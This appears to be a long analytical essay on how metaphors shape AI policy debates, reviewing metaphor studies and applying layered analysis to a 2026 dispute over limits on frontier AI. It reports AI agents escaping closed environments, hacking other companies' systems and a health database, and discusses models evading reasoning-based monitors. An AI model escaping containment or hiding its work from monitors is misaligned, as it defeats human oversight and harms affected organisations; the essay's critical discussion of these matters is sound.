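Some metaphors are only decorative. An editor could replace a columnist's "the genie is out of the bottle" with "nobody can undo the release" without changing the argument. Other metaphors serve as evidence. If MIRI's comparison of AI training with evolution fails, for example, MIRI loses a reason for its conclusion. The most powerful metaphors determine what people think the problem is before they start to argue. For example, a town will look for the source of crime if it regards crime as an infection, but for a hunter if it regards crime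 as a wild animal.

Metaphors matter particularly in law because courts decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In 2000 a federal court in California treated a company's automated searches of eBay's website as a form of trespass. Three years later the state's supreme court refused to extend the idea to a former Intel employee's unwanted emails, because they had neither damaged nor slowed the company's computers. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and reviews cases in which the choice of analogy affected internet policy and, more recently, AI law. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* highlights his contrast between AI as a "critical strategic asset" and AI as a "generally enabling technology". An official who chooses the first label is already leaning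 towards export controls, and one who chooses the second towards subsidies, because governments guard strategic assets and spread enabling technologies.

### Seven images of AI

The picture of AI as a more intelligent species is older than the computer. In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The safety camp usually makes the comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Nick Bostrom used the example in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later called it the gorilla problem.

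People who accept the gorilla comparison infer that the less intelligent party ends up at the other's mercy. But gorillas did not build humans, choose what humans learned or test them before release. Evolution also gave animals a drive to survive, while an AI system gets whatever drives it has from its training. And the more intelligent species doesn't always win, since malaria parasites still kill many people. MIRI's case doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because MIRI separately argues that resources and control help with almost any goal.

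Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, popularized another biological image in 2025 with a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called "Grown, Not Crafted". Alan Turing had suggested a similar idea in 1950, when he proposed building a machine with a child's mind and then educating it. Like a farmer who chooses the field, the seed and the water, a developer chooses the data, the computing power and the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but doesn't design the result in detail.

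The farming metaphor describes training fairly accurately, and it supports MIRI's premise that developers can't simply install the goals they want. It is less accurate about what happens after training. Developers can copy a model perfectly, return it to an earlier state, and read its entire internal state, none of which a farmer can do with a cow, although they struggle to understand what they read. The metaphor can also support optimism, since people bred wolves into sheepdogs thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

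Accelerationists prefer machine metaphors. The British economist Dennis Robertson called trade an engine of growth in the 1930s, and in the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg applied the phrase to technologies with many uses, such as steam and electricity. Andreessen describes technology and markets together as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". In this metaphor, capital and computing power are the fuel, output is the motion, and regulation is a brake. Anyone who pictures AI this way will wonder why a government would want to waste capital and computing power by regulating it. But Andreessen's metaphor leaves out the driver, who decides where the engine takes the car. It also leaves out the exhaust, meaning the harm done along the way, which the ethics camp would raise first.

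The race metaphor comes from international rivalry. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might beat the United States to intelligent computers. In this metaphor, countries or companies are the runners, capability is the distance covered, and a pause means losing. Accelerationists use it to urge their own side on, and safety researchers use it to explain why nobody slows down. However, a footrace has a finish line and leaves the losers unharmed, while the AI race, if MIRI is right, will kill everyone, including the winner.

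People can also make the race metaphor true by believing it, because a company convinced that its rivals are racing will race. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of a race in which teams skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, the danger could rise when teams knew more about one another's progress.

The ethics camp's most famous metaphor, the stochastic parrot, comes from the paper at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls the parrot a fitting analogy.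 He argues that language models do not understand what they produce, and that they cannot lie because they cannot know the truth. In his view, complaints about falsehoods should be directed at the companies that deploy the models.

People who compare language models to parrots tend to move from claims about whether a model understands anything to claims about what it can do. Claims about ability can be tested by observation, while claims about understanding depend partly on what "understand" means. Rehak holds that language models can do nothing except mimic the texts they learned from. That is hard to reconcile with agents that, by OpenAI's estimate, complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them. At least one parrot could also do more than mimic, since a grey parrot called Alex learned to name colours and count small sets of objects.

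Rehak's point about responsibility doesn't depend on the parrot metaphor, because a company should answer for its product whether or not the product understands anything. A lack of understanding doesn't reassure the safety camp either, because a program can break into a hospital's computers without understanding what it is doing.

Extraction is an unusual metaphor because much of it is literal, since miners do dig up the metals in AI hardware. Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's 2018 essay and map "Anatomy of an AI System" followed an Amazon smart speaker from lithium deposits in Bolivia to the scrap heap, and treated users' recorded speech as another raw material. Applying the metaphor to data leads people to infer that someone took something valuable from someone else and owes them for it. But a photographer whose pictures end up in a training set still has the pictures, unlike a place whose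 ore has been mined. She may have lost control over them, future customers, or a fee she was due. These losses have different remedies, so anyone who argues for compensation has to say which they mean.

"Alignment" is itself a metaphor, and the one people notice least. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure they really wanted the purpose they put into a machine, and by 2014 Russell was describing the problem as aligning values. A mechanic aligns wheels or shafts by bringing them into line. People who apply this image to AI assume that there is a line, that a system can deviate from it by some amount, and that engineers can reduce the error.

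In *Culture in the Code*, Sonja Schmer-Galunder of the University of Florida disputes these assumptions. She doubts that anyone can infer people's values from their behaviour and put numbers on them, that such numbers capture what matters, and that values are a suitable thing to optimise. Her best example is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man may stake much of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is plainly outmatched. A system that inferred values from behaviour would classify him as a poor judge of odds, but according to Geertz, the bets were about loyalty and saving face.

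Safety researchers can fairly reply that keeping people alive doesn't require a full theory of Balinese honour. But the alignment metaphor still leaves out the choice of destination, since passengers in a car with perfectly aligned wheels may disagree about where to go.

### One story with two endings

Inayatullah puts myth and metaphor together in the bottom layer of CLA. The futures researcher Adam Cowart separates them, because a myth is a story with a plot. "AI is a more intelligent species" is a metaphor, whereas "People made a mind, it outgrew them, and it turned on them" is a myth, with characters, an order of events and an ending. People who rely on a poor metaphor misjudge what a thing is like, while those who rely on a myth expect a particular event to happen next.

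Schmer-Galunder argues that pessimists and accelerationists think in terms of the same myth, in which humans create a conscious being that either serves them or turns against them. The myth goes back to the Greek stories of Pandora and of Talos, a bronze giant. Modern versions include threatening machines, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, and friendly ones, such as C-3PO and Star Trek's Data. In her reading, both camps take the arrival of artificial general intelligence for granted and disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad.

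Schmer-Galunder uses Bronisław Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands to explain why this matters. The islanders told of ancestors who had come out of the ground at particular spots, and these stories justified present-day claims to the land there. Malinowski regarded such myths as social charters. Schmer-Galunder thinks technology founders justify their own authority in the same way when they cast themselves as visionaries.

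Her argument is stronger on authority than on inevitability. Whether the creature saves people or destroys them, its maker is the main character, which may help explain why reporters ask chief executives about the fate of humanity. But MIRI and Andreessen both think people could still prevent the outcome they predict. MIRI's argument, unlike the films, also doesn't depend on the machine being conscious.

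The ethics camp also has a plot, in which powerful outsiders arrive, take what they want and meet resistance. Schmer-Galunder suggests drawing on stories from other traditions, such as Aboriginal songlines, in which ancestral spirits sing the world into existence and living people have duties to particular pieces of country. A different story might well lead people to favour different policies, but it would not make anyone's forecast false.

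### Taking the comparison out

A reader can test how much an analogy offered as evidence contributes to an argument by deleting it, writing down the remaining premises, and checking whether they still support the conclusion.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control a superintelligence indefinitely, compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what he and other guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They found these eight premises in his argument, though he left the sixth unspoken.

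1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a "perpetual safety machine".
3. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malicious people.
4. With an existential risk there is no second chance.
5. To guarantee permanent safety, someone would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more.
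6. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
7. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, never gives complete certainty, least of all for a system that modifies itself.
8. A system that modifies itself can always store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last.

He concludes that the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run. The deletion removes his first two premises, which weakens his argument more than it seems to. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, which have held in every test. Nobody has found a comparable law that rules out a safe AI. His conclusion gets its certainty from the physics, and none of the other premises can supply it.

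Those other premises make a decent argument for a weaker conclusion. The fifth treats safety as the absence of bugs, but most bugs are harmless, and engineers design aircraft to keep flying when parts fail. The seventh is true, since a proof covers only the specification and some assumptions about the hardware, but it is just as true of software that people already trust with their lives. The eighth depends on whether the system can reach another computer. Developers can't take isolation for granted, as Anthropic found when its models got out of a supposedly closed security test and into other organisations' systems.

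Together these premises make it plausible that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety. They don't show how likely a disaster is, which a government would need to know. A system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure each year would have about a 10% chance over a century, and one with a 1% chance each year would have about a 63% chance. Neither system is guaranteed to be safe, but the second is far more dangerous. Yampolskiy could answer that even 10% is too much when there is no second chance, but that would be an argument about acceptable risk, which doesn't need the machine metaphor.

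Accelerationists need a reason to think that the dangers of AI are small, and Andreessen's manifesto doesn't give one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, does, although he is better described as an optimist than an accelerationist. In one of the three lines of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues found in his interview, he expects that an AI trying to manipulate someone will face that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will act like a spam filter. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, in a game of cat and mouse, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concludes that catastrophic risks, including rogue superintelligence and AI-designed bioweapons, are overstated and manageable.

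Stated without the spam-filter metaphor, LeCun's claim is that a clever assistant will recognise and stop an attacker no cleverer than itself. He may be right, but people tolerate a spam filter's mistakes because a missed message wastes only a few seconds. He also assumes that the assistant will be loyal to its user, which takes for granted some of the alignment that the safety camp doubts. Stated without the cat-and-mouse metaphor, the claim is that people eventually find countermeasures. They often do, but great harm can come first. Scientists had Covid-19 vaccines within a year of reading the virus's genome, which was remarkably fast, but by then the disease had killed more than a million people. The cat-and-mouse metaphor fits only if people survive each failure and can respond to the next threat. Koçak and colleagues also trace much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to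 whether people could recover from a failure.

In the ethics camp, *Culture in the Code* compares AI to a forest planted for timber. Schmer-Galunder takes the story from the political scientist James Scott. Foresters in eighteenth-century Germany planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and their method became the world standard for a century. Then the soil deteriorated, disease and storms did more damage, and the forests began to die, several generations after the planting. She argues that AI built on one culture's assumptions risks repeating this pattern, and that its lack of diversity therefore endangers the whole system.

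If we remove the forest analogy, we must also remove her other examples of healthy variety, from gut microbes to investment portfolios, because they are analogies too. That leaves two factual claims, one about the dominance of English in the training data, which researchers can check, and one about model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found in experiments that developers can avoid the collapse by adding the generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data.

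The forest died partly because its soil did, so the analogy to AI works only if something in AI corresponds to the soil. Flaws shared across models might. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, and a defect common to a few dominant AI models could cause failures just as widespread. That is a good reason to want several independently built models, but it gives much less support to Schmer-Galunder's larger claim about different ways of knowing.

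The test doesn't work on metaphors that define a problem, because taking "alignment" out of a research programme, for example, leaves no list of premises to check. It is more useful to replace the metaphor. People who replace "alignment" with "obedience" will ask who gives the orders, those who replace it with "upbringing" will ask what the system learns from example, and those who replace it with "containment" will ask how to confine it. If a policy looks sensible under only one of these words, its supporters are probably relying on the word.

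### Beasts, viruses and survey panels

None of this shows that metaphors change anyone's mind. The best-known evidence that they do comes from a study of crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest wanted to find the causes or reform schools and the economy. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

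Four more experiments narrowed down the explanation. A single word, "beast" or "virus", produced a similar gap. There was no gap when people only thought of a synonym for one of the words before reading a neutral report, so the word had to describe crime. When people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate further, 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. That gap disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, which suggests that readers use an early metaphor to organise what follows. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) also found the effect when people chose from a list of policies.

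Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that called crime "a problem" and removed other figurative phrases from some of the texts. The metaphor had no effect in any of their four experiments, including one with 1,026 people that was sized to detect a small effect. In the two experiments that also asked about preferences before reading, people favoured enforcement more afterwards, whichever version they read.

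Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the answers differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to social reform. After moving this answer to the social reform category, they found a gap of about four percentage points in the relevant part of Steen's data combined with their own. Under the old sorting, the gap was in the opposite direction to the one they predicted. A result that changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer is not very robust, although they had separate ratings to justify the change. They then ran an experiment without the disputed answer and found a gap of nearly eight points.

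| Experiment | People in the two groups | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphors in the text | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, a single word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new sorting | 876 | 34% | 30% |
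| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The metaphor's effect was about 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.09 in the last, measured by Cohen's *w*, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in their own last experiment the parties differed by 22 points, almost three times as much as the metaphor groups. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 people. But their result was significant only on a one-sided test, and only after they left out the 26% of answers that mixed both approaches equally. A reasonable guess is that a well-placed metaphor changes what a few people in every hundred conclude about a subject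 they have not thought much about.

Most people picture AI quite differently from the three camps. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected about 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. Tools and brains made up about 10% each, search engines 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Growing lifeforms, the group closest to the safety camp's fears, made up 2%. Thieves, the group closest to the ethics camp's idea of extraction, made up 0.5%, or 57 people.

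Over those months the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors also became warmer, though they implied slightly less competence. A model based on the date, people's age, gender and ethnicity, and how much they used AI explained 12% of the variation in their trust in it. Adding their metaphors raised this to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may well have distrusted it first and chosen the metaphor for that reason. Cheng and colleagues analysed trust and willingness to use AI, which are only loosely connected to opinions about regulation.

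In a more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions in human terms, which mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read versions that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured how readers' views changed on 13 outcomes, covering blame for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

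Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. It remained unclear whether the warnings had made readers more worried that humans would lose control of AI. The result on safety testing is less certain, because the questions before and after reading were different and the researchers did not compare the change with that of the people who read the neutral articles. Hou and colleagues think the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but their warning articles can't separate the two completely, since one of them compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

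Human-sounding verbs are also much milder than the images the camps use. In a closer test, researchers would give everyone the same facts about AI, describe it to some as a new species and to others as an engine or a parrot, and then ask which laws they wanted. If the crime studies are a guide, the test would need well over a thousand participants to detect any effect.

Stories may influence legislators more than single words do. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a survey of American state legislators in which narratives about AI persuaded them as much as expert information did. This needn't mean that legislators are gullible, because stories can also convey facts. A legislator who hears about a man jailed because of a faulty facial-recognition match learns who was harmed, how it happened and who was responsible.

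## What does a full layered analysis of one dispute look like?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies, campaigners and a prime minister all called for limits on frontier AI, the most advanced models at a given time. They disagreed about who should set the limits, how to measure them, and whether development should continue. Causal layered analysis suits this dispute because nearly everyone used the same slogan, that people must stay in control.

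### The events

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote on September 6 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. That month OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

On November 12, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,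 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

Ten days later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and urged other developers to adopt it as a basis for shared safety standards. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where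 the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the appeal under the title "We need to draw a line in the sand". Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

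Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's scores, but argued that perplexity had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Some of the companies being sued because they haven't stopped also face an antitrust suit. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

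### What everyone says about control

Accelerationists and AI ethics scholars responded most clearly to proposals of this kind in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In the essay that compared some AI companies to bootleggers, Andreessen wrote that these companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper objected that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

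The parties to this dispute use "control" to mean different things. Andreessen thinks people already control AI, as they control any other software they own. Altman, Brockman and Kaplan treat control as a condition that companies must meet before they go further. The nonprofits argue that the companies have begun to lose control. Gebru and her co-authors would ask which people have control, since AI controlled by only a few executives would still be under human control.

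The nonprofits' claim is the easiest to check. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly closed environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. It also cites agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these accounts are accurate, developers sometimes lose control of particular agents. The plaintiffs add that companies were investigating thousands of similar events, but an investigation doesn't confirm that those events occurred as described. One agent's break-in also doesn't show that people could lose control of AI permanently.

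Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief comment on the OpenAI post. That criticism is fair as long as nobody has named a limit, but it would stop being fair if the companies agreed on a number. Whether perplexity could provide a good number is a question for researchers.

### Testing the yardstick

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every word fragment in a long text and averages the results on a logarithmic scale:

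loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the fragment that came next)

N is the number of fragments. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss, so you can calculate either figure from the other. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began resolving open mathematical problems. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

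Loss describes only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and omits reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures, which show how much this omission matters for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
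| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss suggests it should be the strongest of the four, but it comes third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the same problem in OpenAI's own graph, where pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress between those two models.

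Perplexity may still be useful for a narrower purpose. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI monitors them mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki admits that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. If he is right, perplexity might track how much a model can do unobserved, even though it is a poor guide to the model's overall abilities.

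Researchers could test this by recording the hardest tasks that models with different losses could complete without writing out their reasoning. They could then give each model a hidden second task and count how often the monitors noticed. Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR would have no reason to disagree about the results once they had chosen the tasks. They might disagree about which tasks to include, because MIRI would want to test hacking and deception, while DAIR might add the ability to watch a million people cheaply.

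A limit also has to hold up when companies try to get round it. Kaplan warns that a developer could shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or how it formats the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Published figures on how companies use their computing power would show whether that shift happens. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures, along with measures of how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and would rather count harmless work towards the limit by mistake than leave a loophole.

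Nobody yet knows where on the scale to put a limit. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The choice has also become more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.04 below the current best model's loss would have been almost two years away at the old rate, but would be about three months away at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.

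### Causes and interests

Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules on the grounds that a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. They say that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI also had a legal reason to pause. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the pause came after Florida's filing. Constantin writes that it came after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Both can be true, but a pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint when the company is trying to avoid a court order.

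A company would lose less by slowing down if its competitors agreed to do the same, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust case. That may be why Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that companies could adopt "individually". American courts are more lenient towards rivals who make similar decisions separately than towards those who agree on them.

Each company also favours a measure it already uses. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and Anthropic prefers to include its own capability index. The commercial benefit to each company is less clear. A cap on loss would leave OpenAI free to do more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, so the cap would restrict it too.

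The nonprofits say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. That claim could allow them to sue, even though the harm seems small next to human extinction. California law lets private parties bring this kind of case only if they have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that a group's diverted staff time could count.

Governments have their own reasons. President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and, according to Swenson, has so far encouraged companies to regulate themselves. Burnham cannot regulate American companies' work in California, so an international agreement would give Britain more influence than a British law would.

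### Progress and authority

OpenAI's proposal draws on two worldviews that usually conflict. In OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, a claim Andreessen would applaud. But they also want limits on what the competitors may build. They reconcile the two by treating human control as the reason both to build AI and to restrict it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their concession that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not by itself make it safe to remove the limits.

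The proposal also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that people and machines have in different amounts. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Yet Pachocki, who suggested the measure, had written in September that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next fragment of text better than people did. By this measure AI overtook humans years ago, so a limit on loss can restrict how far one model goes beyond another, but it can't measure how far a model is beyond people.

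The camps disagree more deeply about who may decide. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the limits and goals of powerful AI should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Altman and Brockman still say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the agreement they propose is between AI companies. Pachocki has suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but checking whether a company has kept to a limit doesn't give evaluators a say in setting it.

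The nonprofits want a judge to decide, and Burnham wants governments to agree. Accelerationists would leave the choice to developers and their customers. The AI ethics camp would start with the people an AI system affects, such as the patients whose records were in the Australian database.

Better measurement would not settle this dispute. Suppose researchers proved that training a model past a certain loss would bring a cure for Alzheimer's disease five years sooner and add a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. A patient, a chief executive and a healthy twenty-year-old could all accept both figures and still disagree about whether to go ahead. The way companies, courts and legislatures have handled such decisions before could count for or against letting each of them decide. But whether a company may accept the risk on everyone else's behalf depends on what gives anyone the right to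 impose it.

### Pace, line, alien, product

Supporters of a slowdown speak of "pacing the frontier", which still describes AI development as a race, though one without a winner. A pacemaker sets the speed, but everyone runs in the same direction. Gebru and her co-authors rejected this picture in 2023, denying that the only choice was how fast to run. Pachocki calls racing forward at all costs absurd, but he reasons like a runner in a race when he says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to remain at the frontier.

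A line in the sand is a different image, since anyone can see when somebody has crossed it. It suits Burnham's demand that humans always keep control, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's limits, which are meant to move. If the companies decide when to move them, the limits affect how fast the companies go more than where they stop.

The titles of Pachocki's essay and the nonprofits' lawsuit suggest that different people should deal with the problem. If AI is an alien mind, it has no manufacturer, and the obvious people to call are scientists who can study it and engineers who can build defences. The nonprofits instead object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of "unsafe products" as inevitable. A product has a manufacturer, which a court can order to stop. The antitrust plaintiffs make a similar substitution when they use the legal term "restraint of competition" for what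 the companies call pacing.

The table combines these findings. The accelerationist and AI ethics columns draw partly on the 2023 responses, and no column fully describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

| | Accelerationists | Safety camp | AI ethics camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | People already control AI, and the danger is that China wins | People could lose control permanently, so companies must slow down or stop | Companies are already harming people, and talk of future minds distracts from it |
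| Social causes | Agreements between rivals, and rules that protect large companies | Competition that punishes anyone who slows down alone | The profit motive, and power in the hands of a few companies |
| Worldview | Progress is good unless someone proves otherwise, and developers and customers should decide | Some steps may be irreversible, so an authority able to stop everyone should decide | Progress is a choice, and the people it affects should decide |
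| Metaphor | A race to win | A pace to keep, or a line not to cross | A path that people can leave |

### Back up to policy

The way up starts with a new metaphor. If people compared a new model to a new type of aircraft, they would expect an authority to certify it before anyone used it, and to ground it after a serious failure. The policy would require a licence for each new generation of models, perhaps before training as well as before release, because OpenAI's agent escaped during training. The comparison leaves open what tests would justify the licence. Engineers can safely test an aircraft until its wings break, but MIRI doubts that anyone could safely test a superintelligence to the point of failure.

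The worldview layer suggests dividing the work between independent evaluators, who could estimate what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and elected legislators, who could decide how much of that risk the public should bear. Before voting, the legislators could hear from people AI has already harmed. It would still be unclear which legislature should decide, since an agent trained in California can break into a database in Australia.

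At the layer of social causes, the remedy is a law that applies the same limit to every developer in a country. A company that obeyed it would not lose customers to less cautious domestic rivals, and nobody could accuse it of collusion just for obeying. Evaluators inside each company could check compliance. But the law would not bind developers abroad, and accelerationists would say that China gains whatever American companies give up. Burnham's planned agreement could help only if China joined it and let others verify what its companies were doing.

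The litany could change too. Reporters now quote executives' estimates of the chance of disaster, which nobody can check. They could instead ask each company how many of its agents exceeded their permissions that month and how long the company took to notice. The public could track figures like OpenAI's delay of several days in July from one incident to the next. But companies can report only the incidents they find, so a falling number might mean safer agents or worse detection.

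### What the layers added

An ordinary reading would have found many of these results. Mowshowitz needed no special method to point out that perplexity covers only pretraining. Altman and Brockman explained the competitive problem themselves, and Constantin noticed the missing referee on the day they published. The antitrust suit made the legal problem obvious.

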